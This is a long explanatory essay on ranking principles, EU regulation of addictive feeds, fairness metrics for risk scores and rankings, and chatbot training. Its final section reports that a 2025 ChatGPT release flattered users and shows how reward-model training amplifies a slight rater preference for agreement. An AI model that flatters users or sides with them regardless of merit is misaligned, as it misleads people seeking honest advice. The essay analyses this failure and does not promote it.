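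After the election, the engagement feed contained 23.1% more content that was moralised, emotional or about political groups than the chronological feed. Users of the engagement feed were less accurate in judging what their peers considered acceptable, and thought people disliked the other side more. The diversified feed contained about 6% to 7% less of this content than the engagement feed and made users' sense of the norms more accurate. It had no significant effect on animosity, but it preserved users' enjoyment of Bluesky, which the engagement feed reduced after the election.

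Surprisingly, participants had underestimated how willing their peers were to accept toxic political posts. A feed that corrected this mistake would show people that their peers accept more toxicity than they had thought. A designer may therefore have to choose between conveying norms accurately and encouraging civil behaviour.

Burton and colleagues directly compared several principles. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs, read three-post feeds and stated their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts for these feeds at random, by total engagement, by the votes of the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much a post was likely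 to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

Ranking feeds by approval from the reader's own side left people with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, but they rated those feeds as more insightful. Ranking by approval from both sides increased agreement on some topics. Ranking for accuracy made factual judgments more accurate than either random or engagement-based ranking did. People can agree on something false, so a designer who wants both agreement and accuracy can't assume that ranking for one will produce the other.

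This is a cleaner test of bridging than Diverse Approval because the approval came from real liberals and conservatives. However, it is also much less like ordinary life. Participants in the second stage were not scrolling through friends' photos, and a change of mind after three posts may last only a few hours.

### Who chooses the principle?

The platform usually chooses its recommender's objectives. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Facebook changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions" as a proxy for well-being. By 2021 it had published nothing on whether well-being improved, according to Stray, Vendrov and colleagues. They add that companies tend to address problems one at a time, after the problems have spread, and that solving one can create another. Optimising for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

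An alternative is to rely on experts, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did with its judging panel. Experts know the research, but they are unelected, and a panel of polarisation specialists will probably regard polarisation as the problem to solve.

A platform can also consult the people with a stake in the system. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, did this for Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They held hour-long discussions with five groups of five people, including archivists, developers, researchers and publishers.

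The groups firmly rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a charter. One participant said that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be interesting for that reason. The groups disagreed about whether every collection should get equal visibility or the best documents should stand out. One researcher wanted only charters that matched his search, while another wanted to be "constantly" challenged.

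The researchers derived eight directions for measurement from these discussions. "Collection representation", for example, compares the recommendations with the make-up of the archive, to offset the interests of the 19th-century scholars who decided what was worth recording. The researchers would not have found this aim by measuring engagement. But the directions are not yet finished formulas, and listing everybody's concerns doesn't settle how to trade them off. All 25 participants were professionals or students in the field, whereas a social network with a billion users would have to decide whom to consult before it could use the same method.

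### The Digital Services Act

Legislators can claim a mandate that designers and experts lack. Articles 34 and 35 of the European Union's Digital Services Act go further than its rules on transparency and profiling. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that very large platforms must diligently assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The law thus specifies which harms companies must limit but lets them choose the ranking formula.

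Regulators face the same measurement problem as designers. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalised recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These are sensible indicators, though someone may open an app often because friends keep messaging them.

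The Commission wanted TikTok to introduce effective screen-time breaks, disable infinite scroll over time and adapt its recommender. A company that breaches the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

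In July the Commission announced similar preliminary findings against Meta over Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). According to *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a Verfassungsblog commentary that questions the legality of the Commission's approach, the Commission wanted Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommenders "less engagement-oriented". That phrase doesn't specify how much less, so an engineer could satisfy it by slightly reducing the weight on replies or by rebuilding the whole system.

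On 6 November 2026, in the most direct challenge to ranking by engagement, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believe this is the first enforcement action of its kind in the world. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition, which a system can't detect if it scores each video separately.

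The Commission also said that TikTok's remedies don't work well enough. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. The Commission wants the company to rely on what users explicitly say they want (stated preferences) instead of signals such as viewing time (revealed preferences). Using stated preferences narrowed the political range of feeds in the Twitter audit, so this change may need its own risk assessment.

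Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". The company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, so the case hasn't yet established what the law requires of a recommender. Outsiders will find parts of the evidence hard to judge, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

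Children have more specific protection. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, and in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do so (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers these guidelines the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from users' explicit input.

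The proposed KIDS Act, which the European Commission introduced in September 2026, would turn that distinction into a rule by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. It still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Much would depend on the word "solely", because a platform that gave a user survey 1% of the weight in its ranking score would arguably comply.

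*A Right to Constructive Optimization* criticises the Digital Services Act's approach to recommenders and proposes a positive right instead. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, it argues that the largest platforms perform a public function and should promote people's self-determination and self-development. Such a right would require platforms to do more than avoid harm. It would also need measures of self-development, which are probably harder to agree on than measures of compulsive use.

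### Imposed values and the lack of a neutral feed

A designer who ranks by a principle can be accused of imposing her own values on other people. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues make this criticism of current practice. They argue that companies notice the problems that affect designers and their social circles, and that the solutions favour the designers' own moral views.

One of the prosocial algorithms, Challenging Stereotypes, left out posts that its classifier placed near either end of the political scale, and another ranked posts lower if they expressed moral outrage. People who campaign for an unpopular cause often sound outraged, and at first they rarely have the approval of both parties. A feed that rewarded calm and broad approval might have held back some reforms that nearly everyone now supports. Stray, Baker and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate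 it, but detecting outrage doesn't identify which conflicts a society needs to have. Their participants had consented to the experiment, whereas a platform could change everyone's feed overnight without their consent.

The usual reply, as in the dispute over paternalism, is that engagement ranking isn't neutral. The Bluesky experiment supports this, because the engagement feed changed both what people saw and what they believed about their peers. A chronological feed isn't neutral either, since people who post more often get more exposure. Someone has to choose how posts are ordered, and any order helps some speakers and disadvantages others.

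The reply doesn't justify any particular replacement, though. Designers still need good reasons for the one they choose, and users need to be able to find out which values a ranking serves and object to them. Ranking by principle has an advantage here if the company publishes its formula, because a formula with a few named attributes is easier to dispute than a model that has learned from billions of clicks.

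Letting people choose avoids much of the problem of imposing principles on them. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let users of Bluesky and related apps pick or create prosocial feeds, similar to value sliders. But a principle that concerns harm to others is somewhat less effective when it is optional. In the Bluesky experiment, 5% of participants accounted for 75% of engagement with toxic posts, and they may be the least likely to switch to a calmer feed.

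## Fairness constraints on scores and rankings

An advisory system often has its largest effect on people who never receive its advice. A judge may read a risk score when deciding whether to jail a defendant, and an employer may choose from a ranked list of applicants who never learn that the list exists. Fairness constraints are meant to protect these people. Stray and colleagues describe fairness as mainly about how benefits and harms are distributed among different people or groups. For scores, researchers usually compare errors between groups, and for rankings they compare how much attention each group receives.

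### Three ways for a score to be equal

Much of the research began with a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims were true of the data, and that no tool that met Northpointe's standard could also have met ProPublica's.

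The two sides were holding different things equal. For a tool that flags some people as high-risk, there are three main candidates:

- Precision is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the tool flags.

A judge has reason to want equal precision, so that "high risk" means the same thing for defendants from every group. A defendant who will not reoffend cares more about the false-positive rate, which is her chance of being wrongly flagged. Equal selection rates suit hiring or university admissions, where the law may require similar rates across groups. Chouldechova finds them hard to justify for predicting reoffending, since a court would have to flag equal shares of two groups even if one reoffended much more often.

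### Why the definitions conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and let PPV be its precision. Among N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who don't reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

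FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first factor differs and so does the FPR. Here are two groups of 100 people, each with a PPV and TPR of 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 18 |
| All people flagged | 50 | 30 |
| People wrongly flagged | 20 | 12 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
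| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend. But among people who don't reoffend, the tool is more than twice as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

A designer can lower group A's false-positive rate to 17%, but only by changing the tool's precision or the share of reoffenders it catches in that group. If precision stays at 60%, the tool can catch only about 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's. If it still catches 60% of group A's reoffenders, precision in group A must rise to about 78%, and a flagged person in group B is then less likely to reoffend than a flagged person in group A. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence within two years, so a tool with equal precision for both groups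 was bound to have unequal error rates of some kind.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities instead of flags. Their first condition is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, 30% of the people given a 30% risk should reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who don't.

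A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a tool that gave everyone the same score would meet them, though it would be useless to a judge. Coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. For flags, the formula allows one more exception, when every flag is correct. The false-positive rate is then zero in both groups, however many reoffenders the tool misses.

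The theorem doesn't depend on how anyone produces the scores. A court that replaced its software with judges' risk estimates would face the same conflict.

Which kind of equality matters more depends partly on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova works through the effects of a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer penalty. If a flag adds 12 months, harmless people serve an average of 4.8 extra months in group A and about 2.1 in group B. If a flag led to an offer of job training instead, group A's higher rate of flags would be an advantage.

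### Rearrest is not reoffending

All of these rates depend on who reoffended, but court records show only whom the police caught. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The data then show base rates of 30% and 20%. The definitions conflict in the data even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and the offenders the police missed count as people who did not reoffend.

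Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this problem to dispute the common view that fairness constraints make predictions worse and so put the public at risk. Using causal methods, they found racial bias in the COMPAS data and showed that standard models trained on the data increased it. A constrained model may predict arrests less accurately, but they argue that it need not be less accurate at predicting crime, which is what should matter to a court.

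Their opponents include the computer scientist Sam Corbett-Davies and his co-authors, who accept that arrest data are biased but argue that equalising error rates means giving up some public safety. They reason that Black defendants in the data more often have prior arrests, and that prior arrests predict reoffending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a loss measured against biased labels doesn't measure extra crime. But they also say that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. This limits their own case, because without such data nobody can check whether a given constraint corrects the bias by the right amount. In their review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put more trust in studies of outcomes such as failure to appear in court, which depend less on where the police patrol.

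Whether a score appears fair can also depend on how long researchers follow defendants. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) tested whether COMPAS scores account for racial differences in how soon people reoffend. It detected no disparity within any risk group at first, but one appeared among low-risk defendants after about nine months. Housing, jobs and social support may explain the disparity, in which case changing the algorithm would do little to reduce it. But fewer people have reoffended after three months than after two years, so an early test is less likely to detect a gap that already exists.

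### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam has worked harder than most governments to make a score fair. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. Officials wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that turned up real errors. They also had in mind a national scandal in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

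Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions. The team chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and limited it to 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on the system, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

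The first version still treated groups differently. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
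| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the last looks unfair to Dutch ones. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that caseworkers labelled about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases as deserving investigation, and the city admitted that this labelling was open to interpretation.

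Officials chose to equalise the false-positive share (the second row) because they wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. That aim is sensible, but the measure can hide how often the model flags people who need no investigation. If only 10 of a group's 100 applicants need no investigation and the model flags all 10, the false-positive share is only 10%, even though the model has wrongly flagged everyone it could.

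To shrink the gap, the team reweighted the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. For instance, if 60 of 100 non-Western cases deserved investigation, weighting each of those at 0.83 and each of the other 40 at 1.25 makes each group count as 50 cases. Facts that correlate with a migration background then have less influence on the score.

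On the test data, this made the false-positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost the same. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in precision had grown, and so had the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't examined.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This was roughly the opposite of the original pattern. The model also led to more investigations than before, and the share that found a problem barely changed.

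The model probably flagged too many applicants because its cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applicants in ordinary practice. The reversal has no equally convincing explanation, though chance may have contributed. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. A difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes an earlier study at the city, which had warned that fairness formulas don't always work as intended and depend heavily on the quality of the data.

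In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, though he and others wanted another year to improve it. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

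A council of welfare recipients and advocates had told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's team had removed some variables at the council's request but carried on.

After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were also biased. The city's own analysis found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because the city had never required its staff to pass the test it applied to the software. Still, the pilot gave the city no reason to prefer the software, which was no better at finding errors and had its own biases.

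### What officials do with a score

Equal errors in a score don't guarantee equal errors in decisions. Suppose a tool flags 40% of the harmless defendants in each of two groups. If judges release half of these flagged defendants in one group and a quarter in the other, they wrongly detain 20% of the first group's harmless defendants and 30% of the second's.

The best evidence on how judges use risk scores comes from the first randomised field trial of one, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool, in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it, and this held across race and gender.

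That result is sobering compared with an earlier simulation study of bail, in which a machine-learning model could in principle have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. Those gains assume that judges follow the model's recommendations. The two studies also used different models, and another analysis found that the Public Safety Assessment on its own produced more false positives than the judges did, so following it more often would not necessarily have helped.

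When people override a score, they can bring back a disparity that its designer removed. In Virginia, judges who departed from a tool's sentencing advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences than it recommended. This suggests bias, although judges also know things about a case that the tool doesn't record.

Some of that extra knowledge is useful. A study of 62 judges found a minority whose overrides beat the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The weaker judges tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Banning overrides would therefore prevent some good decisions as well as bad ones. A court could instead record the reasons for overrides and compare the results by group.

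Hiring often involves several stages, run by software and people, and small disadvantages can multiply across them. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, they pass all three at 73% of the men's rate. American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign, so the whole process would fall below that threshold even though each stage is above it.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited such a chain at Barcelona's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. An analyst there turns an employer's wishes into search terms, a commercial platform returns profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist. Men and women did about equally well overall, but in jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate.

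The audit couldn't establish how much of this the software caused, because the vendor kept its matching method secret and the analysts didn't record their reasons. The data also didn't include candidates' qualifications, so some of the gap may reflect differences between applicants. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, a change that an audit of either year alone would have missed.

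### Exposure in a ranking

In a ranked list everyone appears somewhere, so there are no wrong flags to count. The people on it differ in exposure, the attention they get because of their place. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, estimate it with a formula that search engineers commonly use:

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

First place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.50, and the next three 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36.

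In their main example, six people apply for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant suitable. Sorting by relevance puts the men on top, with an average exposure of 0.71. The women average 0.39. Their relevance is about 4% lower and their exposure 45% lower. (Singh and Joachims put the second figure at 30%, which doesn't fit their own formula.)

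They propose that exposure should be proportional to merit, which they measure by relevance:

average exposure of men / average merit of men = average exposure of women / average merit of women

The men's average merit is 0.79 and the women's is 0.76. The total exposure of the six places is fixed, so the rule gives the men an average exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54.

### Re-ranking and randomised rankings

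The simplest remedy is to re-rank the list after scoring, for example by alternating men and women. With a man in first place, the men average 0.63 and the women 0.47, which is much closer to the target, though no fixed order of the six meets it exactly.

A randomised ranking can do this. If the alternating list starts with a man in 57% of searches and with a woman in 43%, men's average exposure is 0.56 and women's is 0.54. The ranking's usefulness to employers, measured as relevance weighted by exposure, falls by about 0.4%.

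Singh and Joachims give a general method for finding the best mixture. It first calculates the probability that each applicant should appear at each rank, maximising expected relevance under the fairness rule. It then splits this table of probabilities into a few ordinary rankings, each with its own probability, and draws one to show each employer. Tying the draw to the employer's identity keeps the list the same when the employer repeats a search.

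This approach is fair only on average. Over thousands of searches the exposures approach their targets, but a small firm that searches once sees a single list, and someone is ranked last. Applicants for a job with a single hiring manager therefore get something more like a fair lottery than equal attention.

The loss of utility also depends on how similar the candidates are in relevance. When Singh and Joachims required equal exposure for men and women regardless of merit, total utility fell from 3.8193 to 3.8031, again about 0.4%. But if the women's relevance had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would have produced the same lists, and about every second name would have been almost useless to the employer.

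In that case, the proportional rule has a different problem because no ranking can satisfy it. It would require giving the men about 40 times the women's exposure, but in a list of six the top three can get at most 1.8 times as much as the bottom three. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a one-sided version that avoids this problem. Under that version, a better item must never get more exposure per unit of merit than a worse one. If a designer applies it to the two groups' average exposure and merit, sorting by relevance passes in the extreme case and fails in the original one, which seems right.

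A designer can also build the constraint into the model's training. According to the survey, this usually reduces accuracy less than re-ranking does. But re-ranking is easier to add to a working system and to switch off if it goes wrong.

Both approaches need a good estimate of who gets seen. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts. An applicant in fifth place with an unusual photo may get well over the 0.39 exposure that the formula predicts. A system that relies on the formula would then give her more exposure in later searches to make up for attention she has already had.

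### Adjusting an existing recommender

Platforms may want to control the exposure of whole categories or suppliers, and they would rather not retrain a large model to do it. NAILS, a method that Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, tested on a Danish newspaper's data, takes the probabilities that a recommender already produces and rescales them:

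new weight = old probability × (target share of category / current share of category)

The weights are then divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a reader's probabilities are 0.5 for a crime story, 0.4 for a sports story and 0.1 for an opinion piece. Across all readers, crime has twice its target share, sport has its target share and opinion has half. Dividing the reader's probabilities by these ratios gives weights of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.2, which rescale to 29%, 47% and 24%. The reader now sees the sports story first. A reader with a strong enough preference for crime would still see the crime story first, because everyone's probabilities are divided by the same ratios. A further setting, from 0 to 1, controls how the new probabilities are mixed with the old ones.

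Kruse and colleagues used logs from more than a million readers of the newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. They tried two targets: the mix of topics that editors had made available and an even split between topics. The table shows how far the average reader's top ten was from each target before the adjustment and at each method's best setting. A value of 0 is a perfect match. CaliRec is an older method that builds each list one item at a time to match a target.

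| Method | Editors' mix: before | Editors' mix: best | Even split: before | Even split: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAILS, highest scores first | 3.80 | 3.42 | 4.87 | 3.16 |
| NAILS, random draw by score | 2.06 | 2.03 | 3.89 | 2.51 |
| CaliRec | 3.80 | 0.50 | 4.87 | 0.03 |

CaliRec is far better at balancing each reader's list, but NAILS came closer to the editors' mix when the researchers added up all the lists. The balance of each list matters to someone who wants every reader to see a range of topics, as some theories of democracy require. For a supplier who wants a fair share of the total audience, the combined lists matter, and one reader can get only sport and another only opinion.

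Moving towards the editors' mix slightly improved the recommender's ability to rank clicked articles above others, while moving towards the even split generally made it worse. Opinion pieces were only 3% of the articles, so an even split makes them much more prominent.

These losses are in predicted clicks, estimated from old logs. Kruse and colleagues leave live tests to future work, and Singh and Joachims also worked with stored data and small examples. Neither paper shows whether employers would trust a shuffled list, or whether readers would scroll past the extra opinion pieces. Smart Check's results reversed between test data and real applicants, which is a reason to find out before relying on the offline figures.

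### Groups and merit

A designer has to know which group each person belongs to before equalising anything between groups. In Barcelona, 24% of the records had no gender and 14.5% had no country of origin. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist at less than a third of the men's rate, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 285 entries. The data included no candidates aged 55 and over, an age group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce, so re-ranking could not help them.

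Correcting bias between two groups can also leave bias against smaller groups within them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that Smart Check might treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. There is soon too little data to check every combination of traits. Two categories each for gender, nationality and parenthood, combined with four age bands, make 32 groups, which leaves an average of 50 people per group in a pilot of 1,600.

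The merit rule is fair only if the merit scores are. Singh and Joachims point out that the women's 0.03 disadvantage might exist only because 3% of employers are prejudiced against women. A rule that makes exposure proportional to relevance would then pass that prejudice on, though in a much weaker form than sorting does. Relevance scores learned from clicks also favor whoever was already at the top. Statistical methods can correct for position, but they can't separate an employer's prejudice from their judgment. A designer who suspects prejudice might prefer to give equal exposure to a pool of qualified applicants and accept some loss of relevance.

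### Can anyone trust the metrics?

Said and colleagues argue that recommender researchers rarely measure fairness, and that those who do usually add the metrics after designing the system. Most studies also report only one run, even though changing the random starting point can noticeably alter the results, so an apparent improvement in fairness may be noise.

Better reporting would deal with much of this. Galdón-Clavell gives the size of each group and a significance test alongside each ratio, and treats results near the 80% threshold with caution. But better reporting won't help if companies choose what to publish. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, yet one study found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted a report. Of the published audits, 96% had passing ratios. Perhaps the tools are mostly fair, but employers with bad results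 also have a reason not to publish them.

A more basic complaint is that a system can satisfy a fairness metric while the underlying injustice continues. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes, and that optimising a model afterwards won't do it. Constraints can still reduce harm in the meantime, since a defendant who wrongly gets a high score can't wait for fairer policing. But a city that spends four years equalising false accusations may neglect other ways to help the same people. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied. That system would also make mistakes, and might well make them unequally, but a wrong flag would result in an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

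## Chatbots that give personal advice

An employee with two young children asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion that would mean longer hours. The answer depends on several representations of what is good for her: the human comparisons of answers used to train the chatbot, the principles its developers wrote for it, and any notes about her that the product adds from earlier conversations. These representations can conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, partly because it had learned from their approval, even though the company's written principles discouraged flattery.

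### Turning comparisons into a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. It starts with a language model that can already predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

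A common source of such ratings is a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score. People compare two answers to the same question, and training adjusts the scores so that the logit rule predicts their choices. For each comparison, it tries to reduce

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0.5 to a warm answer advising the employee to take the promotion, and 1.0 to an answer that consists of a question about what she would have to give up. A rater picks the warm one. The reward model had given that choice a probability of 38%, so the loss is 0.97. Training then raises the warm answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the remaining 62%. With a step size of 0.4, both scores end up at about 0.75.

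Training adjusts the two scores by changing the network's internal numbers, which also changes the scores of similar answers to other people's questions. The reward model can therefore rate answers that nobody has compared, but the raters' habits also spread far beyond the questions they saw.

Training can turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters pick the one that sides with the user 55% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point, and with the standard penalty the best it can do is

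new odds of siding with the user = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot sided with users half the time before training, it does so 55% of the time when β is 1, which matches the raters. When β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. No rater wanted an adviser that nearly always agrees, but each of them slightly preferred agreement in the case at hand.

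### Written principles and stored profiles

Laboratories also publish documents that set out how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The examples in the last column apply the levels to the employee's question.

| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Don't encourage her to rely on the chatbot instead of other people |
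| System | OpenAI's own messages or root rules | Extra protections if she is a teenager |
| Developer | Root and system rules | A career app's instruction to discuss only work |
| User | Her explicit instructions, or a developer's | Be truthful and objective |
| Guideline | Context or her history, even if she gives no instruction | Use a professional tone |

The lowest two levels matter most for personalised advice. In ChatGPT, personalisation should never override anything above a guideline. If the chatbot has a stored note that the employee likes encouragement, it may sound warmer, but it shouldn't tell her that the promotion is wise just because she would like to hear it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it, so that the change is visible.

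The document changes often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 update added the root-level section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which covers relationship advice and loneliness. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how to handle unsupported premises. The employee might introduce such a premise by writing that nobody ever gets a second offer.

The text has to be used in training to affect behaviour. OpenAI considers several things when it chooses reward signals, including agreement with the *Model Spec*, correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Anthropic published a different method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A language model compares two answers against a written principle, and its judgements replace some of the human judgements used to train the reward model.

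Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's current document, as crucial to training. It covers how Claude should weigh the interests of Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and its users. Anthropic may also issue narrower guidelines, for instance on medical advice. Claude should put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they must never conflict with the constitution.

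Anthropic and OpenAI differ over how far a chatbot should act on its own view of what is good. Anthropic wants its model to recognise that the deeper intention is for it to behave safely and ethically. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it dwells on the need to justify the business ethically.

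The product adds the user's profile last, usually as text before the user's question. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) uses a simple version, in which a model is given an article and a transcript of someone explaining her tastes, and must estimate the probability that she would want to read the article. With a similar prompt, the model predicts whether a person would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread in a given situation. OpenAI treats memory as a product feature outside the *Model Spec*, so users can't learn from that document what ChatGPT has stored about them.

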